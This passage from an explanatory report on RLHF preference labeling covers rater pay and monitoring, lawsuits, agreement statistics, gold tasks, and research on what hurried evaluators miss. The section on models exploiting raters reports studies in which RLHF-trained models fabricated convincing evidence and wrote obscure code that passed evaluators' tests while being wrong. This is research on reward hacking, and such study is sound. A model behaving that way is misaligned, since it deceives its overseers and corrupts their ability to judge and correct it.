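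The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the feature that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. Nearly all of them said that projects became more demanding over time while the time limits got shorter and the pay got worse. On one Mercor project, a retail specialist saw the time for each task fall from 8 hours to 5, then to 3.5. Katya, the former journalist, later joined a project similar to her first, with harder tasks, the same time limit and pay that was $8 an hour lower. Infobae cites another of Dzieza's interviewees, a designer who labeled videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Her project ended, and the same work reappeared days later under a new name at $16 an hour.

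Recorded times can also understate how long tasks take. Chris, a television writer on Mercor projects, noticed that people who mentioned going over the limit sometimes disappeared from the chat channel by the next day. He began reading instructions with Insightful switched off to shorten his recorded times. If he still ran over, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid. A vendor that relies on the recorded times would conclude that the limit was reasonable, and might even shorten it.

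Journalists tend to hear from unhappy workers, and most of these workers used pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. Their accounts are good evidence that such practices exist, but not of how common they are.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a contractor, supplies Google with raters who review and rewrite the output of products such as the Gemini chatbot. In 2023, it set up a team of "super raters" that included writers and teachers. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, citing WIRED, says the first super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those GlobalLogic later brought in through outside staffing companies earned $18 to $22.

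The dispute over pay grew during 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers who discussed their pay. Levario, a task lead on the super-rater team, said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. In April, workers published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine. AFP (2025) reported that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September, after several had complained about pay discrepancies and working conditions.

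Raters who believe GlobalLogic dismissed people for complaining have a reason not to report guidelines that don't make sense or time limits that are too short, and a developer needs to hear about both. The timing of the dismissals doesn't prove that complaints were the reason for them.

### The companies' replies and the lawsuits

AI data companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from cheating, by which they mean using AI. Customers who pay for human judgment have an interest in knowing that a human provided it. OpenAI told AFP that it takes action against contractors that breach its conditions.

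The lawsuits concern whether raters are employees. US rules on minimum wages and overtime protect employees but not independent contractors, so their status affects whether a vendor has to pay them for time spent waiting and training. The contracts give raters little protection. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier's terms allow it to hold payments during an investigation and withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation. The terms also let Outlier close an account without notice, for any reason.

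| Defendant | Workers' claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and others, California | Unpaid wages and expenses | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval; no final ruling by November 17, 2026 |
| Mercor, Texas | Misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors; deducting hours before paying | Court order of November 12 on Mercor's requests for arbitration and dismissal; text not public by November 16 |
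| Surge AI | Wage theft and misclassification | Proposed class action |

In the Scale AI case, the defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Lawyers' fees could take about $4.2 million of the settlement, leaving about $8.3 million before other costs. A settlement doesn't determine whether the workers were employees, so other vendors can't use this one to tell whether their own arrangements are legal.

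The workers in the Mercor case argue that the company controls them like an employer by setting their rates, controlling their hours and watching their screens. Mercor wants to move the dispute to individual arbitration, where each contractor would have to bring a separate claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among Mercor's customers but are not defendants. Another suit, filed in California in July 2026, makes similar claims on behalf of thousands of college students and others (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

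If courts required vendors to pay for waiting time, hiring three times as many people as a project needs would become expensive. Raters might then have less reason to rush through each task to get the next one before others took it.

### What hurried raters miss

Anthropic's crowdworkers accepted broken links, which is a simple example of raters skipping a check. If opening a link takes 10 seconds, checking four links in each of two responses would take 80 seconds, more than the one minute left in the example above. A response with links looks well researched even if none of them work. When raters reward that appearance, the reward model learns to score links highly whether or not they work.

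*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how many factual errors raters miss. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They sometimes instructed the models to sound authoritative or cautious, but didn't show the raters these instructions. The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. One group scored overall quality, and another marked errors and was told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample of the responses themselves.

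| Style of response | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% of responses | 20.3% of responses |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, yet the raters found the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven, compared with about one in five in normal responses and more than half in cautious ones. These fractions are rough because the researchers checked fewer responses than the raters did. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so their judgments may be somewhat biased.

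Inattention doesn't explain most of the missed errors. In an earlier round of the study, Hosking and colleagues occasionally swapped in a response to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. A check like this catches people who click at random, but it doesn't show whether raters looked up facts.

The pay suggests that few raters had time to check the responses thoroughly. Raters received £0.60 for marking seven kinds of error in a pair of responses. The median rater earned more than £13 an hour, and so spent an average of less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds on each pair. Raters who gave only overall scores received £0.30 and took less than half as long. Nobody imposed a short time limit, but paying per task was enough to reward speed.

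More time might not have solved the whole problem, because first impressions also mattered. Raters were more likely to mark facts as wrong in a response that didn't fit the prompt, even though its facts were no worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion early and that it affects their other judgments. They also found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had to look for errors first. A developer could therefore put a short list of checks before the final choice, though it would have to pay for the extra time.

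Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly people scored it. A reward model trained on scores like these would probably learn to favor an assertive tone, even in wrong responses. The study's raters gave overall scores instead of choosing between two responses, and they had less training than a vendor's regular staff. A lawyer checking a contract clause should miss fewer errors than a member of the public checking a product description, but a lawyer with one minute left will also have to rely on how confident the response sounds.

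### Models that exploit what raters miss

Once a reward model has learned a rater's shortcut, training can push the language model to exploit it. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that this was partly why their summarizer copied whole sentences.

Copying is easy to spot once someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces errors that people miss even when they are looking. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions and write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training.

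In the first task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take nearly 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The evaluators could read about a fifth of it, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

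In the second task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write and run tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
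| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often in all three cases. In the first case, the evaluators became less accurate than random guessing. Evaluators used nearly all their allotted time both before and after training, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change.

The trained models' errors had become harder to detect. On the questions, these models made up more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed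 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to reject because its mistake was obvious.

These results don't show that short time limits caused the problem, because Wen and colleagues gave evaluators the same limit throughout and the training rewards didn't come from hurried contractors. The first reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and the second from members of the public who compared chatbots online. For programming, the researchers used two simple tests as the reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained model misled people far less often. The weakness was therefore in the rewards, and a time limit may have made its effects harder for evaluators to notice.

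Unlike these evaluators, professional raters usually compare two responses, so a mistake in one may stand out against the other. Some are specialists, and some projects give raters hours instead of minutes. But the language models they judge are much more capable than those in the experiment and may make subtler mistakes. The error rates in the table therefore can't predict those of a vendor's raters. Still, wherever raters can check only part of a response, training favors answers whose errors lie in the part they don't check.

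A developer can test its own time limit with 500 comparisons of its latest model's responses that have carefully verified answers. It could randomly assign raters to two groups, giving one group 6 minutes per comparison and the other 10. At the earlier prices, this would cost $2,250 for the first group and $3,750 for the second.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters short of time can also ask a chatbot for help. After her limit fell to 3.5 hours, the retail specialist at Mercor switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that would defeat them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. All the data companies in Dzieza's report ban this use of chatbots, partly because customers pay them for human expertise.

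Mercor has admitted that it has caught contractors using AI, but neither its admission nor the workers' accounts show how common this is. A survey would probably underestimate it, because raters who admit to using AI could lose their work. Vendors can examine written critiques for signs of AI, but a preference label can be a single click, which looks the same whether the rater read both responses or pasted them into a chatbot.

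There is better evidence on what happens when people see a model's opinion before giving their own. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community discussions about health and local life, with five people labeling each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, sometimes with a note that the suggestions came from AI.

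People followed the suggestions often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, though they were no faster. On the health discussions, people working alone took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 to 91 seconds for those with suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the people who saw suggestions to rate them.

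The change in labels also made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority view of the five people as the correct answer, and a model scored significantly higher when those people had seen its suggestions. A developer could likewise overestimate how well an AI judge agrees with human raters if some of the raters had copied their preference labels from a similar judge.

Ordinary attention checks may not reveal the problem. Participants in the study failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, and the failure rate didn't change significantly when they saw the model's suggestions. They were still reading the excerpts, but the suggestions had influenced their interpretation.

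Labeling themes differs from choosing the better response, and these participants received suggestions without asking for them. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot to save time may copy its answer without reading anything, which would shift the labels further. A specialist who consults one about a doubtful fact might shift them less and could make them more accurate.

A small share of copied labels can have a large effect if the chatbot has a consistent preference. Suppose people choose the longer of two responses 55% of the time, while a popular chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. If raters copy the chatbot on 30% of comparisons, the longer response is chosen 62.5% of the time (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 80%). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores rises from 0.20 to 0.51, so the reward for length more than doubles. The developer would see only labels that appear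 to be human and would probably conclude that people like long answers.

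## Measuring how often raters agree

A developer with only one label for each comparison can't tell a careful judgment from a guess or a copied chatbot answer. To learn more, it can give the same comparison to two or more people and measure the agreement rate, which is how often they choose the same response. Repeat labels cost money, so developers usually collect them for only part of an order. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. Most comparisons went to one rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool.

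A small set of shared comparisons gives only a rough estimate of how often raters agree. If two raters agree on 72% of 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,900 comparisons.

### Published agreement rates

OpenAI and Anthropic published most of the well-known agreement figures between 2019 and 2022. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) adds a newer one, from 33 graduate students in computer science who labeled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data, with two students judging each pair.

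| Project | People compared | Options | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cheerful continuations, 2019 | Raters with one another | 4 | 38% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, 2019 | Raters with one another | 4 | 46% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, 2020 | Raters with one another | 2 | 72% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 2 | 73% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters with one another | 2, within rankings of 4 to 9 | 72.6% |
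| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters with one another | 2, within rankings of 4 to 9 | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, chatbot answers, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | 2 | 63% |
| Graduate students, 2025 | Students with one another | 3 (A, B or no preference) | 59% |

The two lowest figures come from Ziegler and colleagues, who asked Scale's raters to pick the best of four texts. Their paper is inconsistent about whose agreement these figures measure. The main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between the researchers and the raters. A more detailed appendix table gives them as agreement among the raters, and puts agreement between researchers and raters at 44% for the cheerful continuations and 38% for the summaries. The table above follows the appendix.

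### Why the rates are hard to compare

Agreement depends heavily on how different the responses are. In the 2020 project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. A developer can therefore raise its agreement rate by sending raters easier pairs, even if the raters don't improve. The rate will also tend to fall as a model improves and its answers become more alike, as they did during Meta's order for Llama 2.

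The InstructGPT figures may partly reflect this. The raters OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed more often than those who had passed one. The unscreened raters produced none of the training data, so they may have judged an easier mix of responses. Rankings also contain many easy pairs. In a ranking of nine responses, only 8 of the 36 pairs are neighbors.

The treatment of ties can matter even more. The graduate students' labels give an agreement rate of 59%, about 72% or 81%, depending on how ties are counted. The students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite responses on 19%, and on the other 22% only one of them had a preference. "No preference" made up 20% of all their answers, which implies that both students chose it on about 9% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent. Doing the same with the students'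 labels leaves 69% of the pairs. The students preferred the same response on about 50% of all pairs, which is about 72% of those that remain. Dsouza and Kovatchev also report a "soft" rate of 81%, which counts indifference as compatible with any answer.

A developer can also compare raters' choices with its researchers' choices, which measures whether raters judge as the developer would, rather than whether they judge alike. OpenAI trained its 2020 raters on comparisons that researchers had labeled and explained, then kept the raters who agreed with the researchers often enough. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so they were likely to agree with its researchers less often. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on the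 sample than on the full test set. The 63% agreement rate would probably have been even lower if they had included the comparisons on which crowdworkers had only the weakest preference.

The papers also define their margins of error differently. Ouyang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, giving an agreement rate of 72.6% ± 1.5 points for InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, about half the margin of a 95% interval. Their researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so the equivalent 95% interval would be about 8 points either way.

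### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time, but with four responses they will agree only a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two options are equally likely, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, because 0.73 is 0.23 above chance out of a possible 0.50. The table applies the same calculation to some of the published rates, again assuming that every option is equally likely.

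| Comparison | Options | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened InstructGPT raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 2019 raters, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2019 raters, cheerful continuations | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019 researchers with one another, summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |

After this correction, the 2019 raters' 46% agreement is slightly better than Anthropic's 63%, and the 2019 researchers agreed at least as well as the InstructGPT raters. But kappa can't correct for every difference between the tasks. If two of the four summaries are good and nearly identical, raters may all reject the other two but split between the good ones. Kappa counts that split as complete disagreement.

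Kappa also becomes harder to interpret when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from a Scale AI blog post on measuring agreement, two reviewers each accept or reject 50 papers and agree on 35 of them, or 70%. If they both accept 15 and both reject 20, kappa is 0.405. If they both accept 5 and both reject 30, they still agree on 70%, but kappa drops to 0.219. Chance agreement is higher in the second case because both reviewers reject most papers.

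This rarely affects preference labels if the interface shows the two responses in random order, since each position should then win about half the time. It does affect yes-or-no questions such as whether a response gives harmful advice, because raters answer "no" nearly every time. One alternative, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, treats every option as equally likely, as in the table above.

Weighted kappa, a version of the statistic that Nvidia used for HelpSteer3, counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two raters and with missing labels, so it is convenient when different people judge different parts of an order.

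*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappa for two datasets with several labels per comparison. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 0.389 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response. Values from 0.2 to 0.4 count as "fair" on a widely used scale.

HelpSteer3's scores of 0.857 to 0.897 are much higher, but data cleaning could explain most of the gap. Nvidia removed the most discordant labels before calculating these scores, while Zhang and colleagues put the most disputed comparisons back into HelpSteer2. In the graduate students' labels, for example, removing the 13% of pairs on which two students disagreed most raised their weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

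### Mistakes, coin flips and tastes

Low agreement could mean that raters make mistakes, that many responses are equally good, or that people want different things. A simple calculation can test some of these explanations. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it with the same probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

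Agreement of 72% then implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time. If researchers are also right 83% of the time, they should agree with that majority on about 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

Suppose instead that the better response is obvious in 44% of comparisons, and the rest are so close that everybody picks at random. Two people would agree on all the obvious comparisons and half of the others, which again comes to 72%. But a majority of three random choices is still random, so it would match the researchers no more often than a single rater would.

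Stiennon and colleagues incidentally compared these two cases using real labels. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons that enough people had judged. Coin flips alone can't explain such a rise, but several other explanations fit.

| Explanation for 72% agreement | Predicted agreement between a majority of three and a researcher |
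|---|---|
| Everyone is right 83% of the time on every comparison | 78% |
| On every comparison, 83% of people prefer one response and 17% prefer the other | 78% |
| One comparison in five is a coin flip, and everyone is right 87% of the time on the rest | 77% |
| 56% of comparisons are coin flips, and the rest are obvious | 72% |
| Observed by Stiennon and colleagues | 77% |

The test can't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. If 17% of people prefer the shorter summary, a majority of three raters will usually favor the longer one, and so will most researchers. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred the longer summary but chose the shorter one by mistake 17% of the time.

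The result is also less precise than the table suggests. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the rise, and their other figures for agreement with researchers have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. Agreement varied widely across raters and comparisons, so the assumption that all raters are equally accurate on every comparison is wrong. If half the comparisons had 85% agreement and the other half 59%, for example, the average would still be 72%, but the majority would match a researcher only about 76% of the time.

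Whether raters disagree by mistake or because their tastes differ affects what a reward model should learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 83 to 17 split produces a score gap of about 1.6 in either case. If the 17% of votes are mistakes, the gap understates how much better the winning response is, and more careful raters would widen it. If those votes reflect a different taste, the gap describes the raters correctly, but a language model trained on the scores will mostly write for the majority.

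The reason raters disagree also affects how accurate a reward model can be. The agreement rate is the highest accuracy a reward model could reach only if the disagreement comes from raters choosing at random, though people sometimes treat it as the limit in every case. If raters who agree 72.6% of the time are making independent mistakes, a reward model that always identified the right answer would match a single rater about 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, which is close to the limit if those raters disagreed because they chose at random, but well below it if they made independent mistakes.

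Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels. This suggests that a reward model can be more accurate than the individual labels it was trained on, which would happen if some of the crowdworkers' mistakes canceled out in training.

### Asking the same person twice

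A developer can tell one-off mistakes from stable preferences by showing raters some comparisons again later. A rater who always prefers short summaries will choose the short one both times, while a rater who guessed may switch.

Suppose raters agree with one another on 72% of comparisons but agree with their own earlier choices on 86%. If slips are random, each rater slips about 8% of the time. Two raters with the same tastes would then agree 86% of the time, so the 72% must also reflect differences in taste. In the simplest model, a rater holds the minority view on about 11% of comparisons. If raters instead agreed with themselves only 72% of the time, slips could explain all the disagreement.

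The experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev comes close to this test. Each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, the student picked the better of two responses. In the other, the student scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores to see which response ranked higher. The two results matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing between responses.

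The same student favored opposite responses on 12% of pairs when scoring each response on its own and when comparing the two, while two different students favored opposite responses on 19%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that more than half of the direct conflicts between students came from students answering inconsistently. The true share may be lower, because people may notice different things when they score a response on its own than when they compare it with another.

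Only about a quarter of the items that caused large disagreements in one format also did so in the other. If students had disagreed because of settled tastes, the same items should have divided them in both formats. The instructions may have contributed to this inconsistency, because Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student could reward accuracy one day and friendliness the next. A vendor's raters work from long guidelines and should be more consistent.

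### Ratings without a preference behind them

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference data reflects real preferences, argues that some raters have no view to record. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when a study found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. They had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters face similar pressure because a vendor pays them to answer.

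The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then took the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
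|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that just repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

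These 44 cases show ways people can be inconsistent, but not how common each one is, because the researchers chose cases with large gaps. The sorting also required judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues put the greeting in the top row because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain all three scores, but the person may have moved the slider carelessly.

Wording changed people's answers too. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

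Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how unstable ratings affect a majority vote. They grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme relative to random selections of that person's ratings. They called people with a high ratio inconsistent. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people at random and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

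That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that filtering made the labels more accurate. The paper's appendix lists 17 prompts whose label changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, which makes the headline percentage hard to reconstruct. Since using either half changed some labels, part of the effect probably comes from asking different people.

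The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 counts as very consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a nosy question and 90 to a plan to steal medical records counts as less consistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week. This may partly explain why the consistent raters also judged prompts more harshly, by an average of 13.2 points. That figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift caused by filtering. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

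The study found no easy way to screen out inconsistent people in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. The study also leaves open whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

Scores from 0 to 100 are probably less stable than choices between two responses, because raters also have to remember how they used the scale before. Ziegler and colleagues had raters score texts from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project, but the scores drifted as raters got used to the model's new output. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their warning applies most to close comparisons and questions of value, where a rater may have no preference but still have to pick a response. The resulting label looks the same as one based on a firm judgment.

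### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers developed ten categories of disagreement by reading 100 divided comparisons from each dataset. A comparison could belong to several categories.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
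|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

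In one MultiPref comparison, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 comparison, the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater can reasonably prefer either response, because the user didn't explain what they wanted.

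Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Their examples show that reasonable people can disagree about many of these comparisons, but the percentages are weaker evidence. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, so a length difference in a pair that divided raters doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. If a hurried rater chose the longer response without reading either, the resulting disagreement could also be categorized under length. The researchers also had some trouble applying the categories consistently. When three of them independently sorted 50 new comparisons from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

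The categories are still useful for deciding what to fix. A developer can settle many disputes about length and format in its guidelines, add context to unclear prompts, and reduce some conflicts by asking raters about helpfulness and harm separately, as Dai and colleagues did. Raters' tastes in poetry will probably still differ however carefully the developer writes the instructions.

A reward model may hide disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 scores after combining each group of raters' labels into one. When raters agreed on the better of two responses, the model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The predicted gap was nearly as large, at 1.34 points, when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, because combining the labels had removed the evidence of a split.

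Reward models trained on every individual label also failed to separate comparisons on which raters disagreed from those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones at recognizing disagreement, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When raters agree and are wrong

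The formula for agreement gives the same result if p is replaced by 1 − p, so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether its raters are usually right or usually wrong. Raters who are right 83% of the time agree with one another on 72% of comparisons, and so do raters who are right 17% of the time.

Raters are unlikely to be wrong that often across a whole order, but they can be on a particular kind of comparison. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons pair a polished false answer with a plain correct one. Suppose also that each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the false answer in those 200, and an 83% chance of choosing the right answer in the other 800.

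| | Agreement rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary comparisons | 72% | 83% |
| 200 misleading comparisons | 82% | 10% |
| All 1,000 | 74% | 68% |

Adding comparisons that mislead raters raises agreement by 2 points but lowers accuracy by 15. A majority vote among three raters would label only about 3% of these comparisons correctly. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have shared a mistake like this when they favored responses with broken links.

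The 2019 figures suggest that raters shared a standard for summaries that the researchers didn't. According to the appendix, raters agreed with one another on the best summary 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 61% of the time, so the task wasn't entirely subjective. This pattern fits the suspicion that some raters were simply checking for copied sentences. On the cheerful continuations, raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with one another. The figures for agreement with researchers come from only 100 comparisons per task, with a 5-point margin of error, so the evidence is only suggestive.

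Agreement can also rise because people influence one another. In the 2020 project, researchers who judged the hardest comparisons separately agreed about 65% of the time, but the rate reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them spot a detail that one person had missed, but it may also have led the less confident person to give way. A vendor whose raters discuss their answers in a chat channel could report high agreement for either reason.

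Language models agree with each other more than people do. Dsouza and Kovatchev had several models label the same data as the students, and they suggest that the higher agreement may be a sign of bias and a lack of diversity among the models. If a developer replaced its raters with three similar models, the agreement rate might rise even if the models were all making the same mistake.

A low agreement rate is an unreliable reason to discard a rater's labels, because a rater who often disagrees with others may be careless or may be the only one who opened the links. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't make their reward model more accurate. They also found that labels that raters felt less confident about were less useful than the rest but still worth including.

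## Checking the labels and preparing them for training

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so developers need ways to find bad labels besides measuring agreement. They can use gold tasks, second reviews, scores for individual raters and repeated comparisons that show whether raters' standards are changing. They then have to decide whether to drop doubtful labels, give them less weight or train on them as they are.

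### Gold tasks

A vendor can estimate a rater's accuracy from gold tasks hidden in their ordinary work. Scale AI's quality team usually created these tasks by hand. For OpenAI's 2019 order, that would have delayed OpenAI's experiments, and the staff found it hard to pick comparisons whose answer was certain, so Scale built a system that created gold tasks automatically. The system gave each task in a small part of every new project to several of Scale's most trusted raters. If nearly all of them chose the same response, the task became a gold task with that response as its answer. Scale then stopped delivering labels from anyone who scored too low on these tasks.

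This method favors easy comparisons, because even trusted raters rarely agree on close ones. Scale accepted this bias because it wanted to remove careless and unqualified people while allowing honest differences of taste. A good score on these tasks is evidence that a rater reads the texts, but only weak evidence that they can judge between two strong responses.

A consensus can also produce gold tasks with wrong answers. Suppose five trusted raters label the 1,000 comparisons from the earlier example, and a comparison becomes a gold task only if all five agree. Each rater is right 83% of the time on the 800 ordinary comparisons and 10% of the time on the 200 that pair a polished false answer with a plain correct one. If the raters make mistakes independently, all five will choose the right answer on about 315 of the ordinary comparisons and the false answer on about 118 of the misleading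 ones. About 27% of the gold tasks will have the wrong answer, and a rater who never makes a mistake will score only about 73%. A vendor can look for these errors by having an expert recheck any gold task that its best raters often fail.

Raters also learn to pass quality checks without reading carefully. On the project where they chose the most descriptive of four continuations, Scale's audit showed a dip in quality, and the average time per task began to fall. The most descriptive option was usually also the longest, so raters could pick the longest one, stay within Scale's quality threshold and earn more than by reading carefully. Scale added gold tasks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. Someone who always picks the longest option scores 80%, about the same as an honest rater, if it is right in 16 of 20 gold tasks, but only 50% if it is right in 10.

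Scale first served gold tasks at a fixed rate, so it was slow to notice when a rater's work got worse. It later changed the system to send more gold tasks as soon as a rater's work seemed to decline. Its staff also audited raters close to the cutoff to see whether the system was removing good raters or keeping bad ones.

### Second reviews and adjudication

Gold tasks cover only a sample of comparisons, so some developers also have people review the actual annotations. For *Llama 2*, a team of content managers read the annotations and approved the ones Meta would use for training. They could correct small faults in the writing, but they rejected answers that needed major changes and explained how to improve them. These rules suit example answers written by contractors, whereas a reviewer can only confirm, reverse or discard a preference label.

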